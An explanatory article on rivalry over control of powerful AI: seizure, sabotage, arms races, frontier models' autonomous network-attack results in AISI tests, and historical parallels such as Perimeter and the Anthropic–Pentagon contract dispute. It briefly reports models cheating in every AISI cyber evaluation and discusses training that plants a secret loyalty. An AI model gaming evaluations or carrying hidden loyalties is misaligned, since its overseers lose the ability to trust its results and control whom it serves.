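# Who would want control of a powerful AI program: seizure, sabotage, arms races and concentrated power

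## Why a program that makes decisions attracts rivals for its control

Control of an artificial intelligence (AI) program is the power to decide whether it runs, what it does and for whom. Outsiders rarely want control of a firm's ordinary software, such as a spreadsheet. But if a program can do skilled work by itself, in business and in war, other firms, criminals and governments may want to take it over, keep it from a rival or get it switched off. People who study the subject worry about two possible results. One is an arms race, in which each side hurries because the others are hurrying. The other is concentration of power, in which economic, political or military power shifts to so few people that others can no longer check them.

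The programs at issue today are mostly frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States. A user gives such a model a goal in ordinary language and some tools, and the model works through the steps alone, sometimes for many hours. Some steps are consequential decisions, which the program makes without a person approving each one and which change what happens to many people, a lot of money or a military operation. A program that decides which hospital machines to disconnect during a cyberattack makes only a handful of decisions, but all of them are consequential, unlike the enormous number a chess engine makes. Since nobody approves each step, whoever sets the goal and the limits beforehand has most of the power.

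### Five means of control

People hold that power through five things: the weights, the chips, the training, the access rules and the company.

Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run it. Most frontier developers keep the weights on their own servers. Others publish them, as happened with GLM-5.2, an "open-weight" model from June 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that developers who publish weights permanently lose control of them. Others can remove the safeguards, share copies and run them on private machines, and the developer can no longer monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model.

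A model's weights are useless without chips to run them. In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. Chinese firms could still design models, but they were short of the best chips for training and running them.

Training determines what a model will and won't do. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, refuses 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, while its older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Someone involved in training could also use it for worse purposes, such as giving the model a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group.

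When a model stays on the developer's servers, access rules determine who may use it. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it did not release the model to the public but offered it to technology vendors in a scheme called Project Glasswing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

Whoever directs the company that develops an AI program can change the program's training and access rules, and can decide whether to publish its weights. This gives people a reason to compete for control of the company. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he returned to the job within five days of his dismissal.

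A rival rarely needs all five. A thief who copies the weights still needs chips to run them, but can ignore the developer's access rules. A customer with a false account needs no chips, but loses access when the developer closes the account.

### One skill for repair and attack

A technology is dual-use when the same capability can serve peaceful and harmful ends. Software flaws are among the clearest illustrations.

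Suppose a program that opens photographs sets aside room for a title of 100 characters but never checks the length. Someone reading the code notices the missing check, makes a photograph with a title of 5,000 characters, and watches the program crash. These steps are the same whether the finder wants to repair the flaw or exploit it, so nobody could yet tell which. A repairer then adds a line that rejects long titles and opens the same photograph again to check that the program no longer crashes. An attacker instead arranges the surplus characters so that the computer runs them as instructions, and sends the photograph to a victim. Even the repair helps attackers a little, because anyone can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program, and every computer without the update still has it.

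AI models now find flaws in real software. Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws that the software's makers did not know about, some of them decades old. The vendors in Project Glasswing were to use the model to find and fix such flaws, but Infosecurity Magazine reported worries that attackers would eventually get it too. AISI ran several frontier models for two weeks on a test copy of its own research platform, and its engineers found and fixed several real faults. *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026), from New Zealand's NCSC, warns that attackers can exploit newly found flaws faster and on a larger scale, and advises defenders to look for ways AI can help them.

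How good are the models at the attacking half? AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines, and laid out an attack on it in 32 steps, from a first look around to complete takeover. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and gets no human help after that. In April 2026 AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* recorded the first complete solution: Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average, where the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then managed 2 of 10, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May the count stood at 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview, as reported in AISI's *How fast is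 autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

Ten attempts is a small sample, and two equally able models could easily score 3 and 6 by luck. The network also had no defenders, and setting off alarms did not count against a model. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone has given it access.

By December 2026 that conclusion looked too modest for the newest models. AISI's harder network, Zero Energy, has proper security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took it over in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists four caveats: AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human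 team was watching, one important Windows protection was missing, and a badly configured router gave the models a better start than AISI intended. However, AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. A British cybersecurity official cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also said the simulated network may be safer than many real ones. All such counts need care, because AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in every one of its cyber evaluations.

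Help Net Security reports that the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost $168 and took 15.4 hours. That would be cheap for a company that wants to know whether an intruder could take over its network, and for an intruder who could get the model without its safeguards. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, Bank of England and Treasury have told financial firms that current models already exceed what a skilled practitioner could do, faster and at lower cost, and that malicious use threatens market integrity and financial stability.

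### The argument for expecting a struggle

Facts like these can support a general argument that powerful AI programs will attract attempts to seize or stop them. The argument has four premises.

1. One program serves economic and military ends.
2. Whoever controls the program gains power over others.
3. A rival can take or block that control at a cost it can bear.
4. Waiting makes this harder.

If all four hold, many actors will try to seize the program or stop it, and others will hurry or fortify in response.

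The claim that one program serves both purposes is well supported in cybersecurity, where the tests above measured it, but it needs separate evidence in other fields. AISI warns that nobody can infer other capabilities from its cyber results, and a model that breaks into networks may be of little use for planning a military campaign or designing a missile.

Power over others depends on a lead. If every government and large firm has a program of about the same quality, controlling one is useful but gives little power over the others. AISI found that the leading open-weight models match closed models released only 4 to 7 months earlier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A six-month lead is enough to break into many unpatched computers. It is much more speculative whether such a lead could ever grow into a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to let its holder dominate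 all rivals.

Some ways of taking or blocking control are much harder than others. Opening a fake account takes almost no effort, while copying well-guarded weights may take a spy agency. No one can steal a chip industry, but a government that hosts part of one can refuse to sell. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can take the model for free, and blocking them is almost impossible.

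The premise about waiting is the most open to doubt. The speed at which the leading models are improving supports it. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. A government that fears its rival's program and thinks second place means defeat therefore has reason to act before several more doublings, or believes it does. But anyone who only wants a capable tool, including a thief, can wait for the price to fall. AISI estimated that on tasks both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, released four months later for anyone to download, cost $6.12.

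The conclusion depends on what actors believe. A government that wrongly believes its rival is about to gain a permanent lead will behave much like one that is right. Even actors who accept all four premises have options other than seizure and sabotage. They can build their own program, negotiate, or pay for a subscription, as nearly every business does. So the argument gives a reason to expect attempts, but it doesn't show how common they will be or who will make them.

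### To use, to deny or to halt

People who interfere with someone else's AI program can want quite different things, and the difference shows in what would satisfy them.

An actor who wants to use the program needs it to work, so he has no reason to damage it. He will copy the weights, buy or fake access, or take over the company. If the owner offers him a licence on good terms, that may satisfy him.

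An actor who wants to deny the program to others doesn't need to have it. He can cut off a rival's chips, damage its data centre or get the access rules changed. He may well be running a similar program of his own and see no contradiction in that. Offering him a licence won't satisfy him, because he objects to the rival having the program.

An actor who wants to halt the program doesn't want anyone to run it, including himself. This is the hardest of these aims to achieve, because every copy has to stop, and he fails if the weights are published even once. It is also the only one the owner can satisfy by shutting the program down.

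A rival can have several motives, and they can change. A government may begin by wanting a model for its own army, fail to get it, and settle for keeping it from other armies. The same act can also fit more than one motive. A break-in at a data centre could be a theft or preparation for sabotage, and the owner has to choose a defence before finding out which. Extra protection for the weights helps prevent theft. Spreading the chips over several sites makes more sense as a defence against sabotage, but it gives a thief more places to break into.

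### Wiener, Vinge and Hibbard

This worry predates the technology. In 1948 Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar, wrote in *Le Monde* about a future *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who gave the study of control and communication the name cybernetics, replied two years later in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He feared that one person or a small group would use the machine to tighten their control over everyone else. He thought it far too crude to take over by itself. His argument assumes that such a program would give its users power over others and that some people would want to use it for that purpose, but it does not require a superhuman machine.

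In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge (1993), a mathematician at San Diego State University, argued that competition also creates pressure to hurry. He told a NASA-sponsored symposium that humans would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The economic, military and even artistic advantage of every advance in automation is so great, he argued, that forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". This is too strong as a universal rule, since governments have banned or tightly restricted human cloning and biological and chemical weapons, with some effect. The argument is more convincing where the advantage is large and cheating is hard to detect.

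Wiener and Vinge both considered outsiders and competitors. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015; first published online in 2014) considers the person who already has control. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, imagines a corporation called Omniscience that supplies everyone with an electronic companion. From people's conversations with their companions, the company's central AI learns who influences whom across society, which ideas will spread, and how to promote public policies that favour Omniscience. No human can understand the model it has built. The chief executive, who has every means of controlling the AI, gives up trying to understand it and tells it to maximize profits without knowing what he is controlling.

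Hibbard's chapter on politics includes sections headed "Power Corrupts" and "Temptation". He wants developers to act for all future humans and to be open about their work. He admits he is uncomfortable recommending a design he calls collectivist and intrusive, since his political instincts are somewhat libertarian, but he thinks that many competing AI systems may be more dangerous to humans. A single system would end that competition, but the outcome would then depend on whoever runs it.

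### Who might want it: a list from 2016

*Unethical Research* (2016), by Federico Pistono, an independent researcher, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, lists eleven kinds of actor who might deliberately create a malevolent AI. The aims in the table come from the paper. The right-hand column is an inference from the five means of control, and for some of the actors it is little better than a guess.

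| Actor | What it would gain | Means of control within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Militaries | Dominance through cyber-weapons and robot soldiers | Chips and training of their own; access by contract |
| Governments | Hegemony, control of people, the fall of other governments | All five at home, by law or purchase; abroad, weights through spies and chips through export limits |
| Corporations | A monopoly, with competitors destroyed by illegal means | Their own company, training and access rules; a rival's weights by theft |
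| Villains | Rule over the world | Any of the five, but only from high inside a company or a state |
| Black hats (malicious hackers) | Information, resources, wrecked infrastructure | Published or stolen weights; access through false accounts |
| Doomsday cults | The end of the world | Published weights on rented chips |
| Depressed people | Their own death | Ordinary user access |
| Psychopaths | A name in the history books | Ordinary user access; published weights |
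| Criminals | A proxy to carry the risk and the responsibility | False accounts; published weights |
| Deniers of AI risk | Support for their view, sought without caution | Training, if they work at a developer; otherwise published weights |
| Unethical AI safety researchers | Funding and secure jobs | Training, and special access for testing |

Pistono and Yampolskiy offer no cases or probabilities, and they call the list very far from comprehensive. Yampolskiy (2016) cut it to nine entries in a World Economic Forum article, *These researchers are deliberately designing a malevolent AI machine*, by dropping the villains and the depressed. Because the two asked who would create a harmful AI, nearly everyone on the list wants to use one, though governments and corporations might also want to deny a program to their rivals. The most important gap is that nobody on the list wants to halt a program,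 although a state that fears a rival's program, or a citizen who fears all of them, could want to.

The list is also dated because a cult or a gang can now download an AI, whereas in 2016 it would have had to build one, which was unrealistic. The actors in the table from black hats down to criminals have little hope of reaching the chips, the training or the company, so what they can do depends mostly on which weights developers publish and how well the access rules work. Help Net Security reports that the deputy technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models with cyber skills comparable to Astra's during 2027.

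Pistono and Yampolskiy saw that keeping everything closed would not solve the problem. They thought secrecy was ideal for a group with bad intentions, since trade-secret law and appeals to national security would shield it from any oversight, and they pointed out that intelligence agencies had already tampered with closed software and hardware. They conceded that open code would help people who lack the skill to build a dangerous system from scratch, and wrote that the solution was unclear. Keeping the weights secret keeps the program from hackers, cults and criminals, but leaves it with the militaries, governments and corporations at the top of the same list.

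## Older programs trusted with decisions: trading software and nuclear launch systems

Banks and armies let programs make decisions long before frontier models existed. Those programs were crude by comparison, and one of the most destructive followed a selling rule that can be stated in one sentence. But people still stole and guarded them, and at least one government wanted a launch system that its enemy could not stop.

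### The programmer who took Goldman's code

In high-frequency trading, a computer decides within fractions of a second what to buy and sell, and makes a very large number of trades. The investment bank Goldman Sachs acquired its system in 1999 when it bought the Hull Trading Company for about $500 million, according to the Department of Justice. Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer who joined Goldman in 2007, worked mainly on the software that carries information around the system and checks that the system is running properly.

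In April 2009 Aleynikov accepted a job at Teza Technologies, a Chicago start-up, for over $1 million a year instead of the $400,000 he earned at Goldman. Teza had no trading software yet, and its founder wanted a working system in six months, although a team usually needs years to write one from scratch. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012), his last day at Goldman was 5 June. At about 5:20 p.m., just before his going-away party, he encrypted more than 500,000 lines of the bank's source code, sent them to a server in Germany and deleted the record of his commands. Source code is the human-readable text of a program, so whoever has it can change the program or reuse parts of it. He downloaded the code again at home, and on 3 July the FBI arrested him at Newark airport on his way back from meetings at Teza.

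At the bail hearing the next day, the prosecutor, Joseph Facciponti, told the judge that Goldman had raised a wider danger, that somebody who knew how to use the program "could use it to manipulate markets in unfair ways". Bloomberg's *Goldman Sachs loses grip on its doomsday machine* (2009) points out that he did not explain how. Judge Kevin Fox replied that courts deal in facts, not speculation. The government had no evidence that Aleynikov had tried to pass the code on in the month since he took it, and Fox released him on $750,000 bail. Bloomberg's columnist wondered what was stopping Goldman itself from using the program unfairly.

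The claim about manipulation was never well supported. It came from Goldman, which wanted its code back, and two days later a person close to the bank told reporters that the theft had not affected its business.

The code's commercial value is much better documented. The New York Court of Appeals' *People v. Aleynikov* (2018) recounts testimony from Navin Kumar, who had spent a year and a half to two years writing a component that turns the stream of orders from an exchange into a picture of the market. He said it would be easy to use outside Goldman. Software that Aleynikov had placed in an online account of Teza's in June 2009 matched Kumar's component in roughly a dozen design decisions. So Aleynikov had probably begun to share the code before his arrest, though nobody could show this at the bail hearing. The trial judge in that case found no evidence that Teza earned any income from the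 code.

A federal jury convicted Aleynikov in December 2010, and he was sentenced to 97 months in prison. He had served about a year when the Second Circuit reversed the conviction in February 2012, and the court explained its reasons in April. The National Stolen Property Act covers stolen "goods", and the judges held that code sent over the internet does not qualify because the thief takes nothing physical. The Economic Espionage Act covered trade secrets related to a product "produced for or placed in" interstate or foreign commerce. The judges held that this law did not apply either, because Goldman never meant to sell or license its system, and the enormous profits from it depended on nobody else having it.

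One of the judges, Guido Calabresi, agreed with the result but asked Congress to return to the question. Congress did so that year with the *Theft of Trade Secrets Clarification Act of 2012*, approved on 28 December, which extended the law to trade secrets related to "a product or service used in or intended for use in" such commerce. In the House debate, Representative Scott of Virginia said the code could have saved Aleynikov's new employer up to $10 million and two years of programmers' time (Congressional Record, 2012). New York State also prosecuted Aleynikov under its own law, and in 2018 its highest court upheld a conviction, ruling that copying code onto a hard drive makes a physical copy.

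Aleynikov and Teza stood to gain by using the program, and Goldman wanted to keep it from everyone else. Nobody in the case wanted to halt high-frequency trading, but ten months after the arrest, a much simpler program helped show why someone might.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Two regulators investigated: the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares. Their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), begins its account with the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

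Investors were already nervous about Greece's debts. At 2:32 p.m. a large investor, which Mother Jones (2010) names as Waddell & Reed Financial of Kansas, started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth over $4 billion according to *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010). The program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price and however little time it took.

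The rule limits the program to a small share of the market, but it lets the program sell more whenever trading volume rises. Suppose traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute. The program sells 900 in the next. High-frequency firms buy them, don't want to keep them, and quickly sell them to one another, which raises the volume to 30,000. The program then sells 2,700, although no new buyer has appeared. A falling price might have made a human seller slow down, but the rule didn't take price into account.

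The same investor had made a sale of this size within the previous year, using people as well as several algorithms that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell then, compared with 20 minutes on 6 May, according to the official report quoted in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010).

By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. High-frequency traders were mostly passing contracts back and forth, and in one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The E-Mini fell 5% in four and a half minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, more buyers came in, and the price steadied and began to recover.

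The pause covered only the E-Mini. Many firms' trading systems had meanwhile stopped automatically because prices were moving too fast, withdrawing their offers to buy shares. Each firm was sensibly protecting itself, but together they left sellers with almost no buyers, and a few shares sold for a penny. The Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing about $1 trillion, according to CNNMoney (2010). Most prices had nearly recovered by about 3 p.m.

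People disagreed about how much the selling program contributed to the crash. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, said there was no one culprit, and Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that the official account did not convince everyone in the business. In 2015 the US government charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with misleading other traders about demand by placing thousands of E-Mini orders that he planned to cancel. He later pleaded guilty. The slow sale of the same size suggests that the selling rule mattered a great deal, but it took place on a calmer day, so it cannot show that a slower program would have prevented the crash.

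### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was one of the largest share brokers in the United States. Its router, a program, split customers' large orders into small ones and sent them to the exchanges. In the summer of 2012 Knight updated the router for a new service at the New York Stock Exchange, but a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the servers. Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* reports that nobody checked the technician's work.

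That server still had a piece of code on it that had long been out of use. When the new kind of order arrived on 1 August, the old code started up and kept sending orders because it could not detect when one had been filled, according to UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*. Knight's systems had sent its staff dozens of error messages before the flood of orders began, but the staff ignored them.

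For about 45 minutes after the market opened, the router sent millions of orders that no customer had placed. Knight's engineers searched for the cause while it ran. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the servers where it was working, which made those servers run the old code too. The firm lost more than $460 million, according to *Knight Capital Agrees to $12 Million Settlement for 2012 Errors*, and in July 2013 it merged with Getco, another trading firm.

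Knight owned the program and the machines, and employed everyone who had worked on them, but still could not stop the program in time. Owning a program does little good in an emergency without a fast way to switch it off. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in the agency's first case under the market access rule, which requires brokers to limit the risks of their connection to the markets. Lawyers at WilmerHale read the case as a warning that firms need controls to halt a system when it malfunctions.

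### A switch that traders accept

A circuit breaker is a rule that stops trading for everyone when prices move too far. US exchanges adopted the first market-wide ones after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops trading in all US shares for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops it again, and a fall of 20% ends the trading day. Prices on 6 May 2010 did not fall far enough to trigger the market-wide breaker then in force, so within weeks regulators added pauses for single shares. They later replaced these with moving price limits. If a share stays at its limit for 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes.

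Firms that agree on little else tolerate trading halts because they know the thresholds beforehand and the rules treat every firm alike. The halts are also short, and each firm keeps its program and its secrets. Investigators needed months to work out what had happened in the flash crash, but an exchange can halt trading without first finding out whose program is at fault. It can enforce the halt because every order has to pass through an exchange or another regulated trading venue.

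Breakers work well only when the thresholds are sensible. On 24 August 2015 nearly 1,300 pauses interrupted US trading, and many exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of shares that trade as one, fell far below the value of the shares inside them. China introduced a market-wide breaker in January 2016 and dropped it after four days. Its thresholds were so low that traders seemed to hurry to sell before the next halt. In March 2020 the US breaker stopped the market four times during the panic over the pandemic, and the exchanges reopened each time with little dispute.

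Financial regulators have begun to consider the risks of trading by AI agents, programs that choose their own steps toward a goal. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading models might learn that turmoil is profitable and act to bring it about. It also worried that firms using similar models would all sell at once. In December 2025 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the US brokers' self-regulatory body, told firms that AI agents may act without human approval, exceed what the user intended and take steps that are hard to trace. It suggested that firms log what agents do, restrict what they can access and decide when a person must approve their actions.

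These are warnings about what might happen, and the Bank of England had no example of a model causing a crash on purpose. A circuit breaker would still help in such a crash, because it responds to the fall in price, whether a clever agent or a simple rule caused it. It would not stop an agent that manipulated prices by amounts too small to trigger it.

### Perimeter, the "Dead Hand"

Soviet leaders feared that an enemy could stop their forces from firing nuclear weapons. Soviet engineers built a system named Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand, so that the country could retaliate even after an attack had killed its leaders.

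Most of what outsiders know comes from former Soviet officers, above all Valery Yarynich, a colonel who worked on the system. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) and an article by Nicholas Thompson in *Wired* the same year both draw on his account. According to Yarynich, several conditions had to be met in sequence before a launch.

1. During a crisis, the leadership or the General Staff switched the system on. In peacetime it lay dormant.
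2. Sensors looked for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, from the shaking of the ground, light, radiation and air pressure.
3. The system tested its links to the General Staff. If they still worked, commanders were presumably alive and could decide for themselves, so nothing more happened.
4. If the links were dead, the authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. If those officers gave the order, special rockets took off and broadcast launch commands by radio to the surviving missiles.

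The Soviet military tested the rockets successfully in November 1984 and put the system into service early in 1985.

Perimeter let a Soviet leader who doubted a warning of attack wait, because the missiles would still be launched if he died. Without it, he would have had to launch at once or risk dying before he could. From late 1983 the United States was placing Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet planners believed these could reach Moscow within about ten minutes. A warning could also be false, as in September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported five approaching American missiles and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, rightly judged that it was an error. Yarynich thought Perimeter made an accidental war less likely.

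This has some merit, but only if the leaders trusted the system and the sensors worked. The usual deterrence argument fits less well. Perimeter could have discouraged a rival from a preventive attack, one made now because the target is expected to grow stronger, but only if the rival knew about it. The Soviet government kept it secret, so it could mainly have reassured Soviet leaders themselves. Bruce Blair, an American nuclear expert, first described it to the wider public in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

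Accounts differ on how much of Perimeter was automatic. In interviews with American researchers in the early 1990s, Varfolomei Korobushin, a former senior officer of the Soviet missile forces, described a crisis system in which sensors would trigger the launch of all missiles with no commander left alive. Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, said that his colleagues had proposed an automatic system but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, had rejected it. Yarynich insisted that a launch required the officers in the bunker. All three men could have been honest if they were describing different designs or different years. Machines probably handled detection and the transfer of authority, while people controlled the last step.

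In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) call the Dead Hand a precedent for automating launch decisions. If Yarynich was right, that is slightly overstated. They are more convincing when they suggest that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, since the Soviet Union of the early 1980s feared it was becoming one.

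Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand, may still be running. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it existed and was on duty, though no outsider can check. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the former Russian president, mentioned the Dead Hand during a public quarrel with Donald Trump, who responded by announcing that he had moved two nuclear submarines.

### Promises of human control

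In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China jointly affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (last reviewed July 2026) collects this and similar statements from Russia, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. It includes none from Israel or North Korea.

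The promises differ in how much they cover. In May 2026 the Trump administration said it would keep a human in the loop for both "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. Taken literally, "informing" includes the analysis of warnings, where an error like the one in September 1983 would begin. China said in November 2025 that humans must bear ultimate responsibility and keep weapons systems under their control. Russia told the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that human involvement and judgement play a decisive role in its nuclear forces. It had earlier objected to including phrases such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements, because international law does not define them.

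By Yarynich's account, people switched Perimeter on and people sent the final order, so Russia could keep the system without breaking its promise. The US Department of Defense used a stricter definition in 2012, under which a human is in the loop when a weapon needs an operator to select and authorise specific targets. The officers in the bunker would authorise a launch but probably wouldn't choose the targets. Russia and the United States could therefore disagree about whether Perimeter has a human in the loop, and no agreement they have signed would settle it. The Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions, and no active talks among the major nuclear states on how to carry out or enforce the principle.

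A person in the loop can also be a poor safeguard. Rendall and colleagues warn that decision-makers may rely too heavily on an AI's judgement in a crisis, and that adversaries can manipulate AI systems. An officer with four minutes to decide and a confident but wrong assessment on his screen has little more than formal control. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) calls the principle of keeping a person in the loop necessary but "woefully insufficient". Checking compliance would be hard too, because satellites that can count missile silos cannot show which software advises the people inside.

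### Who could stop it, and who wanted it unstoppable

When a trading program malfunctions, its owner can switch it off, and if the owner is too slow, as Knight was, the exchange can halt trading. Traders want their own programs to keep running, but few mind that the exchange can stop them all, because someone else's malfunctioning program could ruin them. Exchanges can also undo some of the damage, as they did after the flash crash by cancelling thousands of trades made at absurd prices.

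Governments want ways to stop their own launches, because a ballistic missile can't be recalled. Soviet leaders could leave Perimeter off, and the officers in the bunker could refuse to send the order. But the system's purpose was to keep the enemy from stopping it. A nuclear circuit breaker like the ones exchanges use would need an outside body with the power to block both sides' launches, and a government that fears a first strike would see that body as another target for the enemy to capture.

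The Soviet leaders gave permission to launch in advance and arranged for authority to pass downwards if they died. This made the system harder for an enemy to defeat, but it also reduced the number of people who could call off a mistaken launch. In the worst case, that decision would fall to a few officers in a bunker with nobody left to consult.

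## The Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of Claude

The Soviet military controlled every part of Perimeter, whereas the US military gets its frontier models from private companies, which train them and set conditions on their use. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two conditions on the military's use of Claude, its family of AI models. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, declared the company a risk to national security, and Anthropic sued.

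### Two limits in a contract

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 they have had Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security work. Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with Anthropic.

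The best source on what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. The military's terms were looser than ordinary customers' and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding.

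Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and couldn't see how the department used Claude Gov. A monitor gave each prompt a risk score, but it couldn't block anything, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. The limits didn't trouble the department at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while they were in force, after 18 months of vetting.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

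A promise to obey the law would still have allowed much of what Anthropic wanted to prevent. US law does not ban fully autonomous weapons, and the department's policy allows them after a review by senior officials. Government agencies have bought records of people's movements from data brokers without a warrant.

### The Maduro raid and the deadline

On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. The operation reportedly used Claude through Palantir, a software company that works for the military. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts a conversation about it in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote that this raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make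 its software stop working.

Nobody has established what the executive asked. Lin found no evidence of whether the worry was about law, morality or Claude's reliability, and no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop anything. Amodei, the company's chief executive, told the department before it acted that he had no objection to the use. One question to a contractor is weak evidence that a company would disable its product during a battle, though officers who had just carried out a dangerous raid may well have resented the question.

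Six days after the raid, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered that every AI contract include the words "any lawful use". That same month, Amodei published an essay calling for hard limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons in democracies. The two sides kept exchanging draft clauses by email, and both complained about the press coverage.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei at the Pentagon. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that he had many other suppliers and that none of them would ever have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the military and everyone who worked with the military. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president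 make companies accept national defence orders and fill them first.

Lin later pointed out that these threats fit badly together, since the Act is for suppliers the country cannot do without. A government can need a supplier it distrusts, but officials who truly feared sabotage would be unlikely to want to force that supplier to keep supplying them.

Amodei publicly refused the demand on 26 February. According to The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*, which draws on reports in the *New York Times* and *The Atlantic*, the talks nearly succeeded the next day. The department was ready to delete phrases such as "as appropriate", which had left it room to reinterpret its promises. The two sides still disagreed about data on Americans that anyone can buy, such as location records and browsing histories. Anthropic offered to let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified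 material gathered under the foreign intelligence surveillance law. In return, it wanted a binding promise that the government would not use Claude on the commercial data, which the department refused to give.

At 3:47 p.m., before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the department and others six months to phase them out. At 5:14, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this ban would have stopped a firm that sells boots to the army from using Claude for its payroll. The government later conceded that no statute allowed the ban.

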